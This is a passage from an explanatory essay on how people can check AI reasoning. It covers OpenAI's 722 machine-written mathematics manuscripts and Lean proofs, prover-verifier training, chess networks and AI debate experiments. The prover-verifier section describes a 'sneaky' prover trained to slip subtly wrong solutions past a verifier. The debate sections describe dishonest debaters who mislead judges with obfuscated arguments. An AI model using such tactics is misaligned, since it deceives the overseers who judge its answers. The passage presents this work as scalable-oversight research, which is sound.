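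According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is proved. But mathematicians who studied the paper to follow the verified argument were reading a different argument, which Lean had not checked.

### The 722 manuscripts

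On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each with a main result and any alternative proofs and consequences. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. If each family has one main result, about 156 have such a proof and about 216 do not.

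A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. One contained a wrong plus or minus sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that this error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. Proofs are usually exhaustive, so a referee who checked only some of the steps could easily miss a wrong sign, but the proof checker Lean would reject the faulty step.

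OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. By the end of November, outside mathematicians had reported more errors and doubts than confirmations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. There seems to be no public count of manuscripts that independent experts have read in full and accepted, which is unsurprising because experts often take months or years to review a major result.

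Until somebody makes such a count, the share of these results that have a justification depends on what one accepts as a justification. A machine has checked an argument for about 42% of the main results. If Sutherland is right, most of the main results have a written argument that is valid or nearly so, but nobody yet knows which ones. Neither figure describes how the model does on research problems in general, because OpenAI chose which results to publish. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

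Several mathematicians found the manuscripts hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of them as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and could not understand it. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, noted that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

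OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data. One of the exceptions is a paper on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, people edited that paper to make it more readable. The company has promised better exposition in future releases.

### Training a model to be followed

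Researchers at OpenAI had studied this problem two years earlier, on much easier mathematics. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used word problems from primary school, such as the following. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is he? (He is 45.)

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model from the GPT-4 family that was trained with a reward only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct. People had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid. They could do this reliably for solutions from before the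 training, but they made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions and took longer to judge them.

To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, called the prover, against a small verifier whose original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. They wanted the prover's solutions to be checkable, a standard that real models can only approximate. A prover's solutions are checkable if they are always correct, the verifier accepts them, and no dishonest prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution.

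Training alternated between the two models. First, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Then the researchers told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. When helpful, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. When sneaky, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. The researchers added these convincing incorrect solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so the sneaky prover had to find new ways to fool it.

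The sneaky prover's tricks became subtler. In an early round, it wrote that 5 times 9 is 36, which anyone who knows the multiplication tables would notice. In a later round, it wrote that if Aliya is 3, then Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15, and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but in the story Shawna is three times as old as Aliya. The mistake is in turning the words into arithmetic, the same kind of mistake as typing `Rat` for `Nat`.

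The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge over the rounds of training, although the verifier was a small model and no person took part. By the end, people could check its solutions as well as the untrained model's. But the prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained purely for correct answers, a loss researchers call the legibility tax.

The method needed problems with known answers and a verifier of the right size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too weak, and one as large as the prover did not become any harder to fool. The experiment also used a single set of primary-school problems, and people had only 45 seconds per solution, far less than the month an expert might spend on a research paper.

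Later work tries to avoid the tax. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested separating the reasoning that finds an answer from the proof that it is correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, follow that suggestion. They first train one model, the solver, purely to be correct. Then they train a second model to translate the solver's solution into a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answer. The solver therefore never has to give up accuracy to be readable. A faithful translation of a wrong solution should also leave the mistake in plain sight, whereas a translator that quietly papered over gaps would make checking harder. The translation may not resemble the way the solver found its answer, but a justification doesn't have to. (Whether a model's written reasoning reflects its computation at all is a separate problem.)

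There is also some evidence that accuracy and clarity don't always conflict. The human judges of the 2026 olympiad solutions in *Beyond Benchmarks* found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of the other models, and GPT-5.4 was one of the most accurate. Some weaker models left out important details, while others buried the argument in long paragraphs. But olympiad proofs are short and their readers already know what a good solution looks like, whereas Bauerschmidt and Lee's colleague were dealing with arguments that nobody had seen before.

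### Proofs that a machine can check and nobody can survey

If a proof passes Lean's kernel but is too long or strange for any person to follow as a whole, do people have a justification for the theorem that they can check?

In one sense, people can check a Lean proof. Barnes and Christiano asked only that a person could judge each step on its own, and a Lean proof meets this condition better than almost any other long argument because each inference applies a stated rule. A trained person could confirm any one inference, but she could not get through them all. Checking ten million inferences at ten seconds each would take her about 14 years of full-time work.

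Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof for the reader. The reader has good reason to rely on it, because the program is small enough for experts to read and anyone can run it again on another computer. The reader then only has to read the formal statement and its definitions. Human referees overlook sign errors, so a theorem with a Lean proof and a carefully checked statement may be better justified than one whose proof two professors have read in full. Rechecking the proof also establishes that the theorem is true, which repeating a neural network's multiplications would not do.

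The other answer is that she has checked the statement and taken the proof on trust. She could confirm inferences for 14 years without learning why the theorem is true. Lee, in an article republished as Superinteressante's *"Matematicalipse"?*, points out that mathematicians have settled what is true by consensus for centuries, and expects their assessment to be the real test of OpenAI's results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent user of Lean, told a meeting at the Royal Society that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. A reader who only knows that the kernel accepted a proof can't see which assumptions it needs or which similar statements are also true, as a reader who understands the proof often can.

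A Lean proof justifies only the statement at the top of the file. This limit matters for the supervision of models, which was Barnes and Christiano's concern. If a supervisor doesn't think to ask about a harmful consequence of a model's plan, verified proofs of other statements won't reveal it, however many there are.

If the aim is only to show that a particular answer is correct, the first answer is more convincing, as long as people can read the statement. That condition can fail even in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe forces between particles. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Part of the problem's difficulty is defining precisely what it means for the theory to exist.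 A formal proof would remove the need to check 1,147 pages of inferences, but experts would still have to agree that its definitions describe the theory physicists use.

On the same day, OpenAI announced another result, a disproof of a well-known conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain logical problems. For this one, it published the Lean proof at once. A group that includes two of the people who proposed the conjecture in 1999 is examining the result anyway. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, they have stressed that their involvement does not certify it.

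## Chess positions judged without calculation

Chess players often make claims such as "White wins from here", and every true claim of this kind has an argument that people can check step by step. If White can force a win, White has a winning move now and another after every possible Black reply, until checkmate. These moves and replies form a branching diagram called a game tree. Anyone who knows the rules can check each step by confirming that White's move is legal, that the tree includes all of Black's legal replies, or that a final position is checkmate.

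Barnes and Christiano's hypothesis is true of these claims almost by definition, since it sets no limit on the length of the argument. However, the size of the game tree makes the argument difficult for people to check.

### How large the argument is

Suppose White can force checkmate on the sixth move and each player has 35 legal moves in every position, a common rough figure. There are 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 quadrillion, ways to play the ten half-moves (moves by one player) before the checkmate. A proof needs far fewer, because it must cover every move by Black but only one good move by White each turn. At best, it has 35⁵, or about 52 million, final positions, which would take a person 73 years of full-time work to check at ten seconds each.

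The proof covers every reply by Black, because a single good defence would refute it. If one of the 52 million final positions is not checkmate, 100 random checks have about a 1 in 525,000 chance of finding it. In a debate, one check could be enough if a debater knew the defence.

Some trees of moves are small enough for a beginner to read in full. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4.

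Other positions can be judged by a short argument instead of a search through the tree of moves. Suppose White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and Black has only a king, which stands in the corner where the pawn is heading. A bishop always stays on squares of one colour. If the corner is the other colour, the bishop can never attack it, so White can't drive the king out and the game is a draw. This argument covers millions of lines of play without listing any. Players use the word "fortress" for a position that the attacker can't break into. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a network that found the only move to reach a fortress and correctly rated the position as drawn.

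### A network that plays without searching

The strongest chess programs, such as Stockfish, search part of the game tree and estimate the value of the positions where they stop. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

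They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the network makes one pass for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest prediction. There are roughly 30 legal moves in an average position. (With 30 instead of 35, the best-case proof above would still have 24 million final positions.)

The largest version solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. It can't have memorised most of the solutions, because only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. Elo ratings are calculated from players' results against one another. In fast games against people on Lichess, the model reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, but against other programs its rating was only 2299.

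| Player | Searches? | Rating against programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2318 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | Yes | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used to make the training data | Yes | 2713 | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that combines a neural network with search. The difference between its two rows shows that search adds about 300 rating points.

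Ruoss and colleagues give several possible reasons for the gap between 2895 and 2299. People and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. People resign lost positions, while programs play on. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes that programs exploit. Strong players who reviewed its games found that a single blunder explained most of its losses to programs. In one game, it took a pawn on h3 with a bishop, and its opponent won the bishop by advancing a pawn to g4, so searching a few half-moves ahead was enough to show that the network was wrong.

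In another game, the network favoured a capture with its rook and rated Black's position as better. Stockfish's rating was the opposite, and on the next move the network's rating reversed to match it. A game tree would have exposed the conflict between the network's two ratings, because a position's value has to agree with the values of the positions that follow from best play.

The network could also rate a position correctly as won and then fail to win it. The training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so a checkmate in three moves scored the same as one in five. Because the network had no memory of its earlier moves, it sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any. The researchers fixed this by having Stockfish choose the move when all of the network's top five moves seemed winning.

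A rating such as "White has a 70% chance of winning" is a forecast about imperfect players. It can't be confirmed from a game tree, because with perfect play every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. The natural evidence for it is how often White has won from positions with the same rating.

Such a record may not carry over to unfamiliar positions. A smaller version of the network was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on each player's back row before the game.

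### Whether the network looks ahead anyway

A network with no external search could still have learnt to look ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues found evidence of this when they studied a version of Leela's network without its search. The network has a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can ask which squares matter to its choice of move.

The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. These puzzles were hard to solve by rules of thumb. For each one, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on the changed position. They then copied the network's internal numbers for a single square from that run into a run on the original position. If the network's choice of move changed a lot, the square must have held information that the choice depended on.

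One square stood out in the middle layers. If White is to move, it is the square where White's second move would land after Black's expected reply. Replacing the numbers for that square lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential of the other squares had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

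The team also found a part of the network that often carries information from the landing square of the later move back to that of the first. They set one number that controls this link to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Finally, they trained a simple program to predict the player's next move after the current one from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

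These results come from puzzles chosen to require calculation, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the solution began with a sacrifice. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

Later work supports the finding but complicates it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela's network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this behavior varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences learnt in training can override the look-ahead, so the network may compute the right move internally and still play another.

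This research begins to explain the computation, but it doesn't supply the missing proof, because a few promising lines leave out most of Black's replies.

### Wins that nobody can explain

For positions with few pieces, computers have produced the complete argument for the result. An endgame tablebase lists every possible position with a given set of pieces and its result under perfect play. A program builds it backwards, first marking the positions where Black is checkmated, then those from which White can move into a marked position, then those where every move by Black leads to a marked position. It repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing new to mark.

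A person can check any entry in an endgame tablebase by comparing it with the entries one move away, but the tables are so large that, as with Lean proofs, people have to leave most of the checking to a computer. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, generating one set covering all positions with seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, took five months on a machine with more than a terabyte of memory. Researchers have used formal verification to prove that the solutions of some smaller endgames follow from the laws of chess.

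ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* describes a seven-piece position, found in 2012, in which White can force checkmate in 549 moves with a queen and a pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight. Most games between people last fewer than 100 moves. White seems to make no progress for much of the sequence, but the tablebase shows that White is winning throughout.

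The chess writer Tim Krabbé called an earlier record, a win in 262 moves, eerie to play through. He compared the experience to having the meaning of life revealed in Estonian, and thought a grandmaster understood the moves no better than someone who had learnt chess the day before.

A long win can still be understandable. Checkmating a lone king with a king, bishop and knight can take 33 moves, but books teach a method of driving the lone king to the edge and then into a corner that the bishop can attack. Nobody has found a comparable method for the 549-move win. People may have missed a shorter reason why it works, or there may be no reason except that every defence happens to fail.

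A tablebase's proof also depends on the rules its makers gave it. In another seven-piece position, which has no pawns, White needs 517 moves to force a winning capture. *Eight-piece tablebases* explains that the same position is also listed as a checkmate in 545 because some tables count the moves to checkmate instead. Under the usual tournament rule, however, Black could claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so "White wins" is true only if the players ignore that rule.

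### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If nobody can read the whole tree, people may still be able to learn the ideas that a network uses instead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts represented inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learnt chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another grandmaster-level network and found that human concepts fade as a position passes through it. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

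*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. It first compared the network's internal numbers on positions from AlphaZero's games with those on positions from grandmasters' games. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games produced more varied patterns, which suggested that those layers might contain ideas new to people.

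To extract a concept, they used AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play from a position and several worse ones. They then looked for a list of weights, one for each internal number in a layer. Multiplying each internal number by its weight and adding the results gives a position a score. The weights had to give positions along the preferred line higher scores than the corresponding positions along the worse lines. (For concepts that AlphaZero seemed to avoid, the scores had to be lower.)

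Many sets of weights can meet this condition, so the method favours one that uses few of the internal numbers. Suppose a layer has three internal numbers, whose values are 2, 5 and 1 on the preferred line and 1, 5 and 3 on a worse one. The weights 1, 0 and −1 give scores of 1 and −2, so they separate the lines. The weights 0, 0 and −1 give scores of −1 and −3, so they also separate the lines, and they use only the third number. Real layers have far more numbers, and each concept has to separate the lines at many steps.

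A list of weights may fit one position by accident and mean nothing elsewhere, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took another AI system that had not learned the concept, trained it on example positions, and measured whether it played similar positions better. The second tested whether the concept was new, by comparing how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could reproduce it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the work, the first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

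In one example, White's queen and rooks point at Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to improve its position, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and add that any such label oversimplifies it.

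Four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, first tried to find the best moves in positions that exemplified the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried new positions based on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's moves more often after this study than before, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

No comparison group took the same tests without the lesson. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve one time in 16. Practice could also have helped all four, or the later positions could have been easier. The players might have learnt only that AlphaZero's answers tend to be surprising, and done better by rejecting the obvious move, whatever the concept. A second group who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions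 would have helped to separate these explanations. The AI student was given a similar comparison, and positions chosen with random weights did not help it.

The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so agreeing with it is usually a sign of good play, but AlphaZero can still be wrong. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that top players can learn unfamiliar ideas from a network's examples, and it reveals little about how much they gain or whether the gain lasts.

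### Using a concept and having a reason

Chess judgements have different grades of justification. People can read the justification for the knight sacrifice on g6 or for a draw by a simple fortress. The 549-move win is justified by exhaustive computation. For most middlegame positions, nobody has computed the tree, so a network's judgement rests on its track record. Nobody seems to have counted how many of a strong network's correct judgements fall under each grade. Puzzle scores would be a poor substitute for that count, because puzzles favour positions with a short, clear solution.

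Learning a concept from AlphaZero isn't enough to take a judgement out of the track-record grade. A grandmaster who now considers withdrawing the queen to c1 has acquired a better intuition, like the bank clerk who recognises forged signatures. Her grounds for trusting it are that AlphaZero usually wins and that similar moves have worked before. The concept may help her choose which of White's 35 moves to examine first, but to justify the move in this position, she would still have to work out what happens after each of Black's replies.

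## Physics and reading questions argued before a judge who knows less

A physicist who sees at once how a floating object will move can usually explain why, unlike a grandmaster with a feeling about a queen move. To justify her answer to someone without her training, she has to turn her reasons into steps they can judge. Barnes and Christiano based their 2020 post on experiments in which people who knew physics tried to do this in debates before judges who knew much less.

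### Expert debaters and lay judges

One debater defended the right answer to a physics problem and the other defended a wrong one. The first judges came from Positly, a service that recruits people for online studies, and many of them paid little attention or reasoned poorly. The researchers then wrote a screening test, which people passed by answering all five critical reasoning questions correctly and getting at least one problem wrong on a physics quiz that was much easier than the problems under debate. Those who passed could follow an argument but were unlikely to know the answer already.

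In free discussion, the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered away from the weak parts of the case, so the researchers imposed a structure. Each debater supported an answer with subquestions and their answers, and the other debater could object to any of these. They then debated one disputed subquestion in the same way, and repeated this until they reached one the judge could decide. Whoever won that last round won the debate.

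Other rules were meant to stop debaters from using a word loosely and later claiming whichever meaning was convenient. When a statement was ambiguous, the opponent could ask the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that point, what it meant. Another person, who knew no more physics than the judges, settled disputes about the wording of the problem. These rules made evasion harder, but they couldn't shorten a long argument.

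### The iceberg question

Barnes and Christiano published part of an argument tree for the correct answer to one problem, about icebergs. The tree's branches are supposed to end in leaves, which are questions simple enough for the judge. The published part has more than 20 questions, and only one branch reaches a leaf.

The honest side would probably lose if the judge had to rule on node 9, because whoever wrote the tree had not considered which sentences from Wikipedia could support it. To repair the argument, the debater would have to discuss all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in the water and even buoyancy in the air. A physicist normally ignores the air because she knows its effect is tiny. A judge who doesn't know this needs either an argument for ignoring the air or a calculation that includes it, and either one makes the tree larger.

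The post compares two such honest trees with trees for false answers. Each honest tree already has around 30 nodes, although the researchers expanded less than half of it. The two sides hardly disagree at the leaves. In the largest disagreement, the honest debater is practically 100% sure of an answer and the dishonest debater is 96% sure of it.

Over a long argument, that difference is enough to change the conclusion. Suppose an answer depends on 60 leaves, each with an independent chance of being right. If that chance is 99.9%, the probability that all 60 are right is 94%. If it is 96%, the probability falls to 9%. The dishonest debater can therefore succeed by calling every step slightly doubtful, without calling any of them wrong.

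The judge then has to decide which of two high probabilities is better. The debaters scored points under a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, a common one of this kind, an honest debater who says 99.9% beats an opponent who says 96% by 0.04 points if the claim is true and loses by 3.69 points if it is false. The judge should favour the honest debater only if she thinks the claim is at least 93 times as likely to be true as false, which means being about 99% sure of it. Few people could justify that much confidence about buoyancy after reading a paragraph on it. Barnes and Christiano also say that the judge often needs to be at least 99% confident, which they call probably unreasonable.

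### A flaw that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can also defend a false answer with a long argument in which nearly every step is true. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, because there is a good argument for the opposite answer, but neither knows which step is wrong. If the judge asks where the mistake is, the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of containing it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

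The judge can't reject every long argument that the other debater says probably contains errors without naming a faulty step. An honest debater may also need a long argument that a few errors would ruin, and a dishonest opponent can make the same claim about it. Every step of the honest argument is right, but so is almost every step of the dishonest one, so the judge would have to check most of an argument to tell which kind it is.

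The honest debater could try to persuade the judge that her opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. But this may be untrue, or she may not know whether it is true. She may also know it only from having seen many similar arguments, which she can't show to the judge.

As far as the researchers could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they were studying. A reader of the post suggested a second debate about whether the argument looked suspicious. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems and feeling that this approach will get messy. Such an expert is like the bank clerk who recognises a forged signature. According to the reply, debate probably works badly for knowledge gained by finding patterns in data.

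It is less clear how hard the flaws were to find. The post links to three example trees, but nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes in them. Ten physicists with a week each might find a flaw that one physicist missed in an afternoon.

### Knowing an answer and writing out the argument

These debates led Barnes and Christiano to think that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson.

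The layperson's version is longer because it has to avoid the expert's concepts. A debate can still work despite the length if those concepts lead the expert straight to any flaw, because the judge then only has to check the step she points to. It becomes difficult when the long version is organised so differently from the expert's thinking that her concepts don't help her find the flaw, or when they do help but she can't convince the judge that they do.

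The conclusion is a judgement based on experience with a few problems, so "far more" could mean twice as many or a hundred times as many. To measure the difference, researchers could collect answers that physicists were 90% sure of, give the physicists a day to write out each argument, and count how many arguments made careful lay judges equally sure.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) proposed a form of debate that resists obfuscated arguments but can establish a true answer only if the honest argument survives small errors in its probabilities. In a comment on their post, Barnes wrote that the honest debaters in her earlier experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

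An open cart rolling without friction slows down when rain falls straight down into it. An expert could argue that the cart must share its momentum with the water. She could also show a film of the experiment, or point out that a cart holding a thousand times its own weight in water would barely move. If three lines of evidence are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them will be right 97% of the time. An argument that needs all three of its steps to be right, each with a 90% chance, holds only 73% of the time.

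However, the first and third arguments about the cart both assume conservation of momentum, so they are not independent, and a lay judge might not notice. Brown-Cohen and Irving themselves ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

If Barnes is right about the tactics, the physics trees were longer and more fragile than necessary, so they are weaker evidence that lay judges need enormous arguments. But better tactics can't help an expert who has only a trained intuition. Barnes thought it was easy to find cases where a model knows something but has no short, robust argument for it, such as translation learnt without any translated texts, though she acknowledged that such cases may be rare.

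She also called for experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with the arguments, and wanted researchers to test whether these judges reach the right answer with very high reliability. Many studies test only whether debate beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin. Irving agreed, and thought most experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments at all.

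### Gap recovered

The 2020 post describes what went wrong in the debates and gives no success rate. A useful measure for later studies is the gap recovered, which is how far an argument raises a judge's accuracy from the unaided level towards the model's own:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the argument − accuracy alone) ÷ (model's accuracy − accuracy alone).

If a judge is right 50% of the time alone and 70% of the time with the argument, and the model is right 90% of the time, the argument closes half the gap between the judge's accuracy alone and the model's.

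Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) report results from a reading test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story and debated a question about it. One defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge saw the question, both answers and the debate, but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. Each debater had three turns of at most 150 words.

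For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

| Judges | Alone | With one adviser | With a debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

If we take 92.5% as the model's own accuracy, the debates closed 28 points of the 32.5-point gap for the human judges, or 86%, while the single adviser closed 55%. For the model judges, the debates closed about 62% of the gap and the single adviser about 13%.

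The human result depends heavily on the upper limit. The 89% comes from an earlier study of people who had read the stories, and using it would mean the debates recovered 97% of the gap. But Khan and colleagues consider 89% a lower bound, because they kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. If a careful reader would answer every question correctly, the debates recovered 70% of the gap.

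The judges were also fairly good at knowing when to trust themselves. After a debate, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. This is useful, but getting one in 17 wrong is still less reliable than Barnes asks for. Most mistakes happened because the honest debater argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations, so better debaters might have conveyed more.

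These judges mainly lacked information. Anyone able to follow the debate could have read the story in about half an hour and answered the question, and a few well-chosen quotations could replace that reading. They give the judge a short argument from a text, like the argument from an encyclopaedia that George Brett played baseball. A quotation about buoyancy helps much less if the judge doesn't understand buoyancy. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters differed from the judges only in access to information, and that a stronger model may have knowledge from its training that no tool can easily cite or verify.

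### Reading one step at a time

A judge in that experiment read the whole debate. Ought's test with film reviews is closer to the factored cognition hypothesis, because each participant saw only one step. It also presented each argument as a bare claim, as a claim with quotations, and as a claim split into subclaims with quotations for each, so we can see what each layer added.

Accuracy was 55% for the bare claim, 65% with quotations, and 69% with subclaims as well, using the rule that worked best for each version in hindsight. The experts' verdicts counted as the truth, so the upper limit is 100%. Quotations alone closed about a fifth of the gap between the bare claim's accuracy and that limit, and the full trees closed a little under a third.

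Participants who judged a main claim from its subclaims accepted one more true claim and rejected one more false claim than those who judged it from quotations. That difference is much too small to show that splitting a claim helps. Those given subclaims could also see up to 600 characters of evidence, compared with 400 for those given quotations.

The best rule for the full trees rejected a step if even one participant's estimate was below about 23%. Participants tended to believe what they saw, and their average estimates were usually above 50% even for false claims.

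One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the words "rich kids" and "brats," which could easily describe teenagers. Other parts of the review showed that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. Anyone who read all 5,000 or so characters would probably have realised this, but the opposing expert had trouble finding a 200-character quotation that showed it. The evidence was spread across a page but involved no difficult concepts, and Ought expected larger trees to cope with it better.

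The claims were also easier to support than a random sample would have been. The same person wrote each claim and its tree, and had instructions to choose claims that suited a tree of this size.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

Researchers can test whether arguments make up for a judge's weaker reasoning only if the judge has all the information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gave the judge full information in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind patterns on a grid. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the debate, and decided whether the answer was correct. The same researchers added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

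They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who approves everything scores badly. The last column below shows the gap recovered, calculated from these scores. This version of the measure is strict because its upper limit is a perfect score instead of the stronger model's score.

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Judge sees only the answer | Judge sees the debate | Gap recovered |
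|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.906 | 67% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.833 | 51% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.773 | 40% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.690 | 14% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.739 | 4% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.791 | 1% |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.746 | −2% |
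| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.575 | −13% |

Elasky and colleagues report a more favourable result for mathematics because they compare debate with a one-sided presentation, in which the proposer keeps defending its answer. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after the one-sided presentation and 0.746 after debate, but it did just as well, at 0.750, when it read only the answer.

On code and logic, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the three pairings where it helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than after a one-sided presentation. Some critics pointed to an input on which a program failed, or a place where a proposed rule contradicted the grid. A single failing input is a readable argument that a program is wrong, but showing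 that the program is right requires accounting for every possible input, which a short speech can rarely do.

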